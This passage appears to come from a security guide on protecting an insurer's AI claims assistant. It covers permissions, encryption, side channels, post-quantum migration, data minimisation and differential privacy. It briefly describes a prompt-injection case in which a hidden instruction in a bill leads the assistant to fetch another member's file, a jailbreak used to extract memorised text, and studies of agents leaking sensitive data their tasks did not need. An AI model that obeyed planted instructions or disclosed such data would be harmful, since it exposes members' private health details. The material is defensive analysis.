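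Detection is still useful because staff can suspend an account after repeated suspicious uploads and check what it sent before. Filters also reduce harms that permissions cannot prevent, such as a false summary that leads a clerk to approve a bad claim. But an insurer that can afford only one of the two should start with permissions. SpruceID similarly argues for restricting an agent's capabilities, because the restriction limits the damage even when an injection succeeds.

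### What the limits cost

Tight limits can make an agent useless. A clerk may reasonably ask whether anyone else has claimed for the same car accident, but an assistant whose token covers only one claim would have to refuse. If this happens often, managers will widen the tokens until they cover everything. The insurer could instead build a tool that searches all claims for a matching accident and returns only "yes" or "no", with a referral to the fraud team. Each tool takes time to build, so the insurer would start with the requests that its rules block most often.

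How much these limits reduce task completion seems to depend heavily on the method. The filter tested on AgentDojo lowered the completion rate by 28 percentage points and CaMeL lowered it by seven, while Progent and choosing tools in advance lowered it little or not at all. These figures leave out the labour of writing and maintaining rules, which is probably the main burden of permission policies in a real company.

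SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) objected that requiring human approval for every agent interaction adds needless overhead. Suppose the assistant makes 12 tool calls per claim and a clerk handles 25 claims a day. Approving every call would mean 300 decisions a day, or 50 minutes at ten seconds each, and few clerks would still be reading the requests carefully by the end.

Frequent permission requests can cause what NIST calls consent fatigue. NIST compares it with attacks that send someone login requests until she accepts one to make them stop. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly every request is likely to miss a harmful one.

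The best solution is to ask for permission less often. Anthropic found in 2025 that running its coding agent in a sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, because the agent could work freely where it could do little harm. NIST also mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a planned series of actions once. For the dental appeal, the clerk could approve a plan to read the file, draft a reply and send it to the member's address, and the software would block any other action.

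Payments should keep their separate approval because they are few, costly and hard to reverse. The insurer can check whether approvers review proposals carefully by occasionally inserting a harmless test proposal with an obvious error, such as a $900 payment for a $90 bill. If half the approvers accept it, the insurer would do better to send them fewer proposals and have the software refuse any payment that does not match its bill than to add more approvals.

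## Encrypting data and models in storage, in transit and in use

Permissions and task tokens control only requests that go through the insurer's software. Someone who steals a backup drive, taps a network cable or administers the vendor's servers can bypass it. Encryption protects the data from these people by making it unreadable without a key. The CSF has one outcome each for data in storage, in transit and in use.

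| State | Example at the insurer | Whom encryption keeps out | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage (PR.DS-01) | Member files and the search index on disk | Thieves who copy disks or backups | Data that running software has decrypted |
| Transit (PR.DS-02) | A prompt on its way to the vendor | Eavesdroppers on the network | Data at both ends; the size and timing of messages |
| Use (PR.DS-10) | A member file in the model's input | The operator of the machine, and intruders with the operator's powers | Whatever the approved software gives out; hardware that an attacker can open |

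Encrypting data in storage, in transit and in use does not stop someone with permission to read it from disclosing it. If a hidden instruction in a physiotherapy bill leads the assistant to request another member's file, and the assistant's permissions allow this, the storage system will decrypt the file as usual. Limits on what people and agents can access are therefore still needed alongside encryption.

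### Stored files and their keys

The insurer could encrypt its whole retrieval store with one key. Anyone who obtained that key could then read everything, and replacing it would mean encrypting everything again. Envelope encryption avoids both problems by using two layers of keys. When the insurer adds a member's file to the store:

1. The storage software creates a new random key for that file, the data key.
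2. It encrypts the file with the data key, using a standard cipher such as AES.
3. It sends the data key to a key service, which encrypts it with a master key and returns the result. The master key never leaves the service, which usually keeps it in tamper-resistant hardware.
4. The software saves the encrypted data key beside the encrypted file and erases the readable copy from memory.

To open a file, the software sends the encrypted data key back to the key service. The service checks that the account may use the master key, decrypts the data key and logs the request. A thief who copied the entire store could not read its 2 million files, because their 2 million data keys are also encrypted. Monitoring the key service can also help detect misuse, because an account that suddenly requested 50,000 data keys at night would stand out.

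The insurer should use different master keys for member files, the search index, logs and backups, so that a developer who needs to decrypt the debugging log cannot also decrypt the files. Staff who run the storage should not also manage the keys, because one person would then have both the encrypted data and the means to decrypt it. In the SP 800-53 catalogue, SC-28 covers protecting stored data and SC-12 covers managing keys.

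NIST's key-management guideline, SP 800-57, generally recommends using such keys to encrypt new data for no more than two years. Two layers of keys make replacement faster. If the member files average 10 MB, or 20 TB in total, re-encrypting them all at 200 MB per second would take about 28 hours. To replace only the master key, the key service has to re-encrypt 2 million 32-byte data keys (64 MB in total), which takes about half an hour at 1,000 keys per second. Replacing the master key does not help if an intruder has already obtained readable data keys. The insurer then has to re-encrypt the affected files with new data keys, and it still cannot recover copies that the intruder took.

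Losing a master key would be as bad as losing the files it protects. An attacker seeking a ransom could delete the key instead of encrypting the records, so the insurer should keep a protected backup of the key, require two people to approve any deletion, and delay the deletion by a few weeks.

Some vendors let customers hold the master key for data they store with the vendor, such as prompt logs. Holding the key lets the insurer cut off access when the contract ends, but it provides little secrecy before then, because the vendor's software can obtain the data keys whenever it needs them.

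### Why embeddings need the same protection

The search index contains an embedding for each passage in the store. Although embeddings are only numbers, they can reveal the original text, so keeping them in a separate, unencrypted database can expose the passages. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to guess the original text, convert the guess into an embedding, compare it with the real one, and correct the guess repeatedly. The method recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from the embeddings of a set of clinical notes.

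Thirty-two tokens are roughly two dozen words, enough for a name, a diagnosis and a date. Longer passages are harder to recover exactly, and the attacker must be able to query the embedding model, but many such models are public. The insurer should therefore give each embedding the same classification as its passage and encrypt the index with its own master key.

The search software normally has to decrypt the index to compare embeddings, so an intruder on the running server could still read it. Model weights have the same weakness. The vendor can store them under envelope encryption, but it has to decrypt them to run the model.

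### Messages on the network

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects most web traffic. When the insurer's software connects to the vendor, each side creates a temporary secret and sends the other a public value derived from it. The vendor's server also sends a certificate and a signature, which prove that it belongs to the vendor. Both sides then combine their own secret with the other's public value to derive the same session key, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly compute from the public values. They use that key to encrypt their messages and detect tampering.

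The current version, TLS 1.3, normally uses new secrets for every connection, so someone who recorded the insurer's traffic and stole the server's private key a year later still could not read the recording.

The protection ends at the server that decrypts the message. This may be the vendor's front-end server, some distance from the model, or a server belonging to another company that handles the vendor's web traffic. The insurer should ask where decryption happens and whether the message is encrypted again for the rest of the route.

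### What packet sizes and timing reveal

TLS hides the words of a message but not its approximate length. This matters little for most websites, but language models produce answers one token at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. If each word were sent separately, the packet with "chemotherapy" would be nine bytes longer than the packet with "the". The packets therefore form a long series of sizes and intervals that varies with the subject of the answer.

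In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise a conversation's topic from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets alone. They wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and mixed them with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They then collected the encrypted traffic from 28 language models' answers and trained classifiers on packet sizes, timing or both. The classifiers often scored over 98% on a measure that combines missed conversations and false alarms, where 100% is perfect.

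They also estimated how well the attack would work when only one conversation in 10,000 concerns the topic. For many models, the attacker could find 5–20% of those conversations without any false alarms. The attack requires training on traffic from the particular model, and the researchers did not test conversations with several turns. They expect that longer conversations would reveal more, and that watching one person repeatedly would make the attacker more certain.

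OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of a streamed answer, and Mistral added a similar field. Microsoft said its change reduced the attack enough that it no longer considered it a practical risk. But in the study's own test, random padding lowered the classifiers' score by only 4–5 percentage points. Injecting fake packets gave moderate protection but doubled or tripled the traffic. The researchers expect attackers and providers to keep adapting to each other.

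At the insurer, 400 clerks send their questions through the same connection, so an eavesdropper might learn that somebody asked about HIV but not which member the question concerned. A member who used a chatbot on the insurer's website from home would be easier to identify. In both cases the insurer could turn off streaming and send the whole answer at once, which reveals only its total length and the time it took. Clerks have to review the draft anyway, so they can probably wait ten seconds for it.

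### Processing data in protected hardware

The vendor's server has to decrypt a prompt before the model can process it. Confidential computing is meant to protect the data while it is decrypted, even from the vendor's administrators. The processor creates an isolated environment and encrypts its memory with a key that only the chip holds. The operating system can start or stop the environment but cannot read its contents. With recent Nvidia GPUs, the protection also covers the GPU that runs the model, and the processor and GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

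The insurer still needs to know that the vendor is using such an area and what software is in it. When the area starts, the chip calculates a measurement of the code, a short value that changes if anyone alters a single byte. In remote attestation, the insurer sends a random number, and the chip signs that number and the measurement with a key certified by its manufacturer. The random number prevents the vendor from replaying an old answer. The insurer's key service releases the key to the member files only if the signature is valid and the measurement matches that of the software the insurer approved.

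Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the approved version saves every prompt to an ordinary log, attestation will still succeed while the insurer's data leaks. Someone therefore has to inspect the code, and Apple publishes the software for its own system so that outside researchers can do this. Each update also changes the measurement, so it needs a new approval. A vendor that updated its software weekly would require 52 approvals a year, and most insurers would probably have to leave those to an auditor.

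Confidential computing now slows language models only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model queries and almost none for larger models and longer inputs. Most of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues found that throughput fell by 4–8% on an H100, a Hopper GPU. At these rates, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take less than one second longer.

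Several large companies use the technique or something close to it. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. In 2025 Meta announced a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google introduced Private AI Compute. Anthropic published research on a design that would protect its customers' data and its own model weights. Microsoft rents out cloud machines with protected H100 GPUs, so the insurer could also run an open-weight model itself without relying on the cloud's administrators to keep its data secret.

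### Attackers who can open the server

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeated this protection with cheap equipment but required physical access to the hardware. In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester and colleagues inserted a device costing about $50 between the processor and its memory and broke the protections of Intel and AMD chips. *WireTap*, by another group, used a somewhat more expensive device to extract an Intel attestation key. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

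*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues), by largely the same researchers as *WireTap*, extended the approach to newer servers, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address identically each time, so the researchers could recognise repeated values passing to and from memory and work out secret keys. They recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. With such a key, a dishonest operator could run any software on an unprotected machine and sign a false report that the approved version was running on a protected one. The insurer's key service would accept the report and release the decryption key. The method also undermined attestation for Nvidia GPUs.

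Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia also pointed to the need for physical security. These responses are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but a customer who has read only that the hardware protects data from "the cloud provider" might reasonably expect more protection. Software flaws are easier to repair. StackWarp, an attack on AMD processors that researchers in Germany published in January 2026, required control of the host system but no physical access, and AMD issued updates to address it.

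Confidential computing is still worthwhile for the insurer. It defends against a curious administrator with remote access and an intruder who takes over the vendor's operating system, both of which are more likely than someone soldering wires to a server. But the contract should state who operates the data centre and how they control access to the machines, since the reliability of the attestation report now depends on that as well.

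### Computing without decrypting

Two other methods do not require trust in the hardware. With homomorphic encryption, the insurer encrypts a prompt, the vendor runs the model on the encrypted prompt without ever holding the key, and the insurer decrypts the answer.

Secure multiparty computation splits the data among several servers. To add 50 and 30, for example, the insurer could split 50 into 17 and 33, and 30 into 9 and 21. One server adds 17 and 9, the other adds 33 and 21, and the insurer combines their results, 26 and 54, to get 80. If the insurer splits the numbers randomly, neither server learns the original numbers. Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications for each token. The method also fails if the servers' operators secretly share what they hold.

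| Method | What the insurer has to trust | Published speed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip maker, the approved software and the data centre's physical security | At most about 8% slower than usual on an H100 |
| Homomorphic encryption | The mathematics and its own handling of the key | Under 100 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters (*Cachemir*, 2026) |
| Multiparty computation | That the servers' operators do not collude | About five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters (*PUMA*, 2023) |

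Both methods in the last two rows are too slow for a claims assistant. At these speeds, a 200-token reply would take up to five and a half hours with homomorphic encryption and nearly 17 hours with multiparty computation. The rows do not show which method is faster, because the studies used different equipment and come from different years.

Newer designs try to protect only part of the computation. The security firm zkSecurity describes MOSAIC, which disguises the numbers in a model's large multiplications before sending them to an outside computer. It works on models of about 70 billion parameters at nearly the usual accuracy. Designs like this may make cryptographic protection practical for large models sooner than fully encrypted methods.

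The older methods are already useful for simpler calculations. For example, two insurers could use multiparty computation to find claimants who billed both of them for the same operation, without showing each other the rest of their files.

### The lattice attack of November 2026

A sufficiently large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods that TLS has traditionally used to agree on session keys and sign certificates. It would threaten AES with 256-bit keys much less, so the insurer's envelope encryption is fairly safe as long as AES also protects the data keys. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a new attack on versions of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, but the attack did not affect AES as companies use it.

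In 2024, NIST published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The most important for secrecy is ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a key, while ML-DSA provides digital signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Both use lattices with extra algebraic structure to speed up the calculations.

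On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published an attack that exploits this structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, gives its running time, ignoring smaller factors, as:

n^(poly(k) × log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component of the lattice, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is some polynomial in k. The attack's running time grows slowly with n. If an attack took 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512. If it took n^(log₂ n) steps, the same change would raise the number only from 2^64 to 2^81. Making the components larger would therefore add much less security than cryptographers had believed.

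These figures illustrate the growth rate, not the number of operations the actual attack needs. CIRG estimates that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest version of ML-KEM. Previously known attacks need vastly less computation and are still far from feasible. ML-KEM also keeps n at 256 and gains security by increasing k, so the result does not directly describe how the standard grows stronger.

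The rest of Anthropic's findings were reassuring. It found no better attacks with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of its results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices.

The panel expects improvements to the attack soon but does not know whether they will make the standards easier to break in practice. It advises organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the existing methods with far fewer resources. It also recommends using the highest security level an application can support, combining methods based on different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace one method with another. In a statement on December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards. It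 urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

*Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) advises companies that already use ML-KEM to do nothing for now. This does not conflict with NIST's advice, which is mainly for those who have not yet moved to it. Ryan argues that a company is more likely to expose its data through a mistake in a hurried change than through this attack, and the evidence supports this. The attack matters more for secrets that must be kept for decades, and for homomorphic encryption, because most practical versions of it rely on related structured lattices.

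### The findings that nobody has published

On December 2, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House cyber office said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of classified and military systems to speed up their transition. In its guidance, the NSA lists several methods to remove, including some that commonly protect websites, and suggests RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. It does not say that anyone has broken the listed methods, none of which the government had approved for classified and military systems.

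Outside experts have tried to infer the rest. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin reasons that some elliptic curves are probably no longer strong enough, but that AI seems to have made no progress on factoring large numbers, since RSA is still accepted. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects other views. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suspects an attack on common 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken", a word cryptographers also use when an attack is impractical. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected too.

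Most of this is inference or hearsay, and the accounts disagree about RSA. But several point to elliptic curves, which is enough to affect the insurer's planning. Until now, the main reason to replace elliptic curves was the threat of a quantum computer that might be years away. If an ordinary computer could break them, even at great expense, a well-funded attacker could begin reading recorded traffic much sooner.

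A hybrid key exchange is the best available answer to both discoveries. It combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both to get the session key. ML-KEM still protects the connection if the rumours about elliptic curves are true, and the elliptic curve still provides whatever strength it has left if someone finds a practical attack on ML-KEM first. The usual hybrid adds only about 1 KB in each direction when a connection opens, and major browsers and many web servers already support it. NIST's final transition report, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), also covers hybrids, and *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) notes that the report confirms a way for products that use them to pass federal validation.

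### What the insurer should move first

According to *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026), US federal agencies must use post-quantum key agreement in their most valuable and critical systems by the end of 2030, and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The October report adds that NIST will discourage RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. These dates may soon change, since Soghoian notes that NIST has promised a more aggressive timetable. They do not bind a private insurer, which has a better basis for choosing the order in which it migrates its own systems.

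An attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once the means exist, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting such data. The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule for judging the risk is to add the number of years the data must stay secret to the number of years the company needs to finish its transition. If the total is greater than the number of years until someone can break the current encryption, some data will become readable too early. For example, a 30-year-old member may want her psychiatric history to stay private for 50 years. If the transition takes three years, current encryption would have to hold for 53, but Microsoft has warned that quantum computers capable of breaking it could arrive within five years.

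| Order | What to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connections that carry medical details over outside networks: prompts to the vendor, claimants' uploads and transfers of backups | Attackers can record them today, and the details stay sensitive for decades |
| 2 | Archives and data keys that the insurer encrypted with RSA or elliptic curves | A stolen copy will become readable when the method fails |
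| 3 | Connections inside the insurer's network | They carry the same details, but an attacker has to break in to record them |
| 4 | Signatures for logins and software | A forgery is useful only while systems still accept the old method |

The first step is to find out where the insurer uses public-key methods. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA's guidance begins with such an inventory and also recommends TLS 1.3. The insurer can add the results to the asset list in its profile. The vendor must also support a hybrid exchange for the connection between them. It may already do so, because in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, promised to support the transition.

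Moving the prompts first does not protect traffic that somebody has already recorded, so each month of delay adds to the medical details at risk. Signatures can usually wait, but if the insurer buys scanners or network equipment that it will keep for ten years and cannot update, it should require post-quantum signatures for their software now, or it may have to replace the hardware early.

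## Collecting, exposing and keeping less data

Data minimisation means collecting, using, exposing and keeping no more data than a stated purpose needs. It limits the harm when access controls and encryption fail, because an attacker cannot steal a record that the insurer has already deleted or decrypt a diagnosis that was never in the prompt. However, the CSF barely covers data minimisation.

### A requirement from outside the CSF

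None of the 106 outcomes in version 2.0 of the NIST framework calls for holding less data. The closest is ID.AM-08, under which an organisation manages its systems and data throughout their life cycles. NIST merged an older outcome on data destruction into it. An insurer that chose to keep everything for 50 years, and managed it carefully, could still achieve ID.AM-08. GV.OC-03 covers legal obligations, including privacy, so it requires data minimisation only where a law already does.

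During the consultation on version 2.0, the security specialist Rasmussen proposed an outcome for minimizing the storage and use of sensitive data, but NIST did not add it. Rasmussen warned that every new outcome adds to the compliance burden, but this one would also save work, because a company doesn't have to encrypt, back up or monitor data it no longer has.

The laws are clearer than the CSF about limiting data. Article 5 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose and restricts how long an organisation may keep it in identifiable form. In the United States, HIPAA requires health insurers to make reasonable efforts to limit most uses and disclosures of medical information to the minimum necessary. The insurer therefore has a legal duty that might not appear in its CSF profile.

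NIST deals with data minimisation mainly in its Privacy Framework, and the new version 1.1 adds a section on AI. According to *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026), the section covers the risks that developers may train models on data collected without consent and that a model may infer people's sensitive details. Its advice includes deciding how much personal data a model needs. The framework's outcomes remain general. In the April 2025 draft, NIST withdrew an outcome on AI systems to keep the list technology-neutral (NIST, 2025).

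An adapted framework for AI should therefore import minimisation explicitly. The table pairs outcomes from the 2025 draft with controls from SP 800-53.

| Stage | Privacy Framework outcome | SP 800-53 control | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing fields | CT.DP-P4, selective collection or disclosure | SI-12(1) | The assistant receives the claim, without the member's full history |
| Preparing training data | CT.DP-P2, limiting identification | SI-12(2) | Staff remove names and duplicates from past claims |
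| Writing prompts | CT.DP-P5, derived values | SI-19 | "Over 65" replaces a date of birth |
| Logging | CT.DM-P9, minimised log records | AU-3(3) | Logs hold file numbers instead of file contents |
| Deleting | CT.DM-P5, destruction according to policy | SI-12(3) | Expired files disappear from every copy |

These controls belong to NIST's privacy baseline, while the planned AI overlays assume the moderate security baseline. A company that adopted only the security baseline could miss all of these controls. Data Governance Signal's *NIST finalises Privacy Framework 1.1* reports that an official mapping from the CSF to the new Privacy Framework is still in development, so the insurer should treat its own table as provisional.

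### Choosing fields for a narrow purpose

A minimisation rule limits data collection to what a stated purpose requires, so a broad purpose makes the rule weak. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) observes that companies tend to define purposes as broadly as "improving services", which can justify collecting almost anything. The paper suggests limiting an agent to the data needed for the task its user has authorised.

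For the insurer, the purpose could be to answer a clerk's question about one claim. That usually requires the treatment code, the date, the amount billed and the policy's limits, but rarely a Social Security number, an employer's name or ten years of medical history. The claims system can also simplify some of what it sends. If the question is whether a member has met her deductible, it can send the assistant "yes" or "no" instead of a list of her bills.

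The insurer could test a shorter list of fields by running the assistant on 300 closed claims twice, once with all the fields and once with the shorter list. Experienced clerks would compare the drafts without knowing which was which. If none of the 300 drafts got worse with the shorter list, the insurer could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drafts for similar claims would. Removing one group of fields at a time would show which groups matter.

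A random sample may contain no organ transplants or disputed accidents, so unusual claims need a separate test. Clerks should be able to request a missing field for a particular claim. If they request the same field every day, it probably belongs in the standard set.

### Removing details from prompts

The insurer's software can replace a member's name with "Member A" before sending a prompt to the vendor, then restore the real name in the finished draft, so the vendor never receives it. This does not guarantee anonymity, because a rare disease and the name of a small town may be enough to identify someone.

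*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) measured how much sensitive detail a prompt could lose before the answer got worse. Its algorithm could keep each detail, remove it or make it more general, such as by changing a city's name to "a city in the north-east". The algorithm tried versions of the prompt, from least to most revealing, until one produced a good enough answer.

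On real, open-ended prompts, GPT-5 could do without 85.7% of the sensitive details, needed only a general version of another 8.6%, and needed the remaining 5.7% in full. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, could do without only 19.3% and needed 69.7% in full. A company that runs a small model on its own machines to protect data may therefore have to give it more personal detail than a large model run by a vendor would need.

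The experiment shows what is possible but does not provide a ready-made filter. The search has to start from the full prompt and test many answers, and models used to predict the result directly tended to generalise details that could have been removed. The researchers also found weaknesses in using a language model to judge the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, so clerks should check at least a sample. Claims may allow less removal than ordinary prompts because the diagnosis often determines whether the policy pays.

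### Agents that disclose more than a task needs

An agent can wrongly disclose data that it was allowed to receive. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to request a missing invoice from a physiotherapy clinic. The assistant writes a letter that mentions the member's treatment for depression, which was in the same file. No attacker is involved, and the letter contains no other member's data, so the rule against disclosing other members' data would not prevent this disclosure.

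*AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents doing simulated web tasks used potentially sensitive information only when the task required it. Agents built on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude models were all prone to using such information when they did not need it.

*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured a similar problem. The researchers gave agents access to simulated emails, notes and other records, asked them to write a message, and checked it for information the recipient should not have. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to rely on instructions alone.

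One alternative is to filter what the agent sees. *Minim* (2026) describes a trusted local program that gives each element of a web page two scores from 0 to 10, one for sensitivity and one for how necessary it is to the task. The researchers planted invented secrets, such as login codes, in shopping, Reddit and Gmail pages. They combined 150 page structures with 27 types of task to produce 5,403 cases, and kept 662 for testing. A login code is an easy case because it is sensitive and usually irrelevant to the task. At the insurer, a diagnosis may score 10 on both scales, and someone still has to decide whether the agent should see it.

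Another approach is to restrict the data that leaves the system. *ToolMinimize* (2026) proposes auditing an agent's tool calls and rewriting them to expose less data. For routine letters, the insurer could use a simpler method, a form with spaces only for the claim number, the missing document and a deadline. With no space for free text, the assistant could not add a remark about depression. It would still need free text for appeals, where a clerk reviews the letter.

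No standard test covers all these problems yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* that MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, plans to create benchmarks in 2027 based on its draft list of privacy risks.

### Training data and memorisation

Removing a name from a prompt does not stop a model from outputting that name if it memorised it in training. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered 76.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel almost word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. With a jailbreak, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1, which eventually refused to continue.

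A famous novel appears many times in training data, so these figures are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could recover one person's record. But models can memorise personal data too. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 memorised passages. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

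Repetition in training data greatly increases the risk that a model will reproduce that data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) that a model produced a sequence about 1,000 times more often if it appeared ten times in the training data instead of once. An insurer's archive is full of repetition, because one member's details may appear in a claim, three reminders and an appeal. If the insurer fine-tuned a model on past claims, removing duplicates would be a sensible first step.

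Removing duplicates may also improve the model. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues reported in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022) that models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text a tenth as often and needed fewer training steps for the same or better accuracy. The insurer could check this by training one version on the full archive and another on the cleaned one, then comparing them on claims left out of both training sets.

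Filtering out names leaves some behind. If a million files contain five names each and the filter catches 99% of the names, 50,000 remain. The insurer should therefore first ask whether it needs to train on real claims at all. Retrieval can supply a member's file when a clerk needs it, and the insurer can delete that file later.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a computation. Let D be a set of records, and let D′ be the same set with one record added or removed. A randomised training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S:

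Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the main limit, and a smaller value gives more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small extra allowance, which developers usually set far below one divided by the number of records. With ε at 1, adding or removing one member's record can raise the probability of any result to at most about 2.7 times its original value, plus δ. If a model trained without that record had a 1% chance of producing a certain sentence, a model trained with it would have at most about a 2.7% chance.

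The limit also applies to membership inference. The next table assumes an attacker who starts with a 50% belief that a record was in the training data, and it ignores δ.

| ε | Largest change in a result's probability | Attacker's greatest possible confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks usually achieve much less. Still, a vendor that advertises "differential privacy" without giving ε has disclosed very little about how much protection it offers.

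The usual training method is DP-SGD, which Abadi, Chu and colleagues introduced in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights to reduce its error. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

1. The software picks a random batch of examples and calculates a separate gradient for each.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length. If the maximum is 1 and one unusual claim produces a gradient of length 5, the software divides that gradient by 5.
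3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to the maximum length, and averages the result.
4. It adjusts the weights and records how much privacy the step used up. Training has to stop when the total reaches the chosen ε and δ.

Clipping limits how far any single claim can move the model, and the noise hides the remaining influence. Larger batches help because the same noise has less effect on the average, though they require more computation. If the noise added to the sum has a typical size of 1, it changes the average by 0.01 in a batch of 100 and by 0.001 in a batch of 1,000.

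Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it is trained with differential privacy. Google trained this 1-billion-parameter model with differential privacy from the start (ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰). When given 50 tokens from a training document, the model showed no detectable tendency to reproduce the next 50. But it answered only 11% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size. The scores were 52% and 73% on easy science questions, and 68% and 74% on physical common sense. Google compared VaultGemma's overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

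The large drop in trivia makes sense, since a fact that appears in only a few documents looks much like a private detail. The drop might matter less to the insurer, whose assistant gets its facts from retrieved files. Using DP-SGD to fine-tune an existing model also tends to reduce accuracy less than using it to train one from scratch. The comparison on unseen claims would show whether the private version was good enough.

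The insurer also has to check what counts as one record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens, so the model can still learn something that appears in many sequences. If the insurer protected each claim separately with ε at 1, a member with ten claims would have an effective ε of 10, and the factor of 2.7 would become about 22,000. The insurer should therefore treat all of a member's claims as one record. The guarantee covers only training, so it would not stop the assistant from revealing a file it had just retrieved.

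### Retention and deletion

The insurer needs a limit on how long it keeps each copy of the data, including copies that software makes automatically. The limits below are only examples, because state laws and contracts may require the insurer to keep claims records for years.

| Copy | Why the insurer keeps it | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages in working memory | To answer the current question | End of the session |
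| Saved answers for reuse | To answer similar questions faster | One day |
| Full text of questions and answers | To handle complaints and investigate incidents | 90 days |
| Prompts held by the vendor | To let the vendor detect abuse | None, or up to 30 days by contract |
| Entries in the search index | To find passages in active files | Until the file becomes inactive |

Past use is a good way to test a retention limit. If investigators opened 2,000 log entries last year and only 12 were more than 90 days old, staff could check whether any investigation would have failed without those 12.

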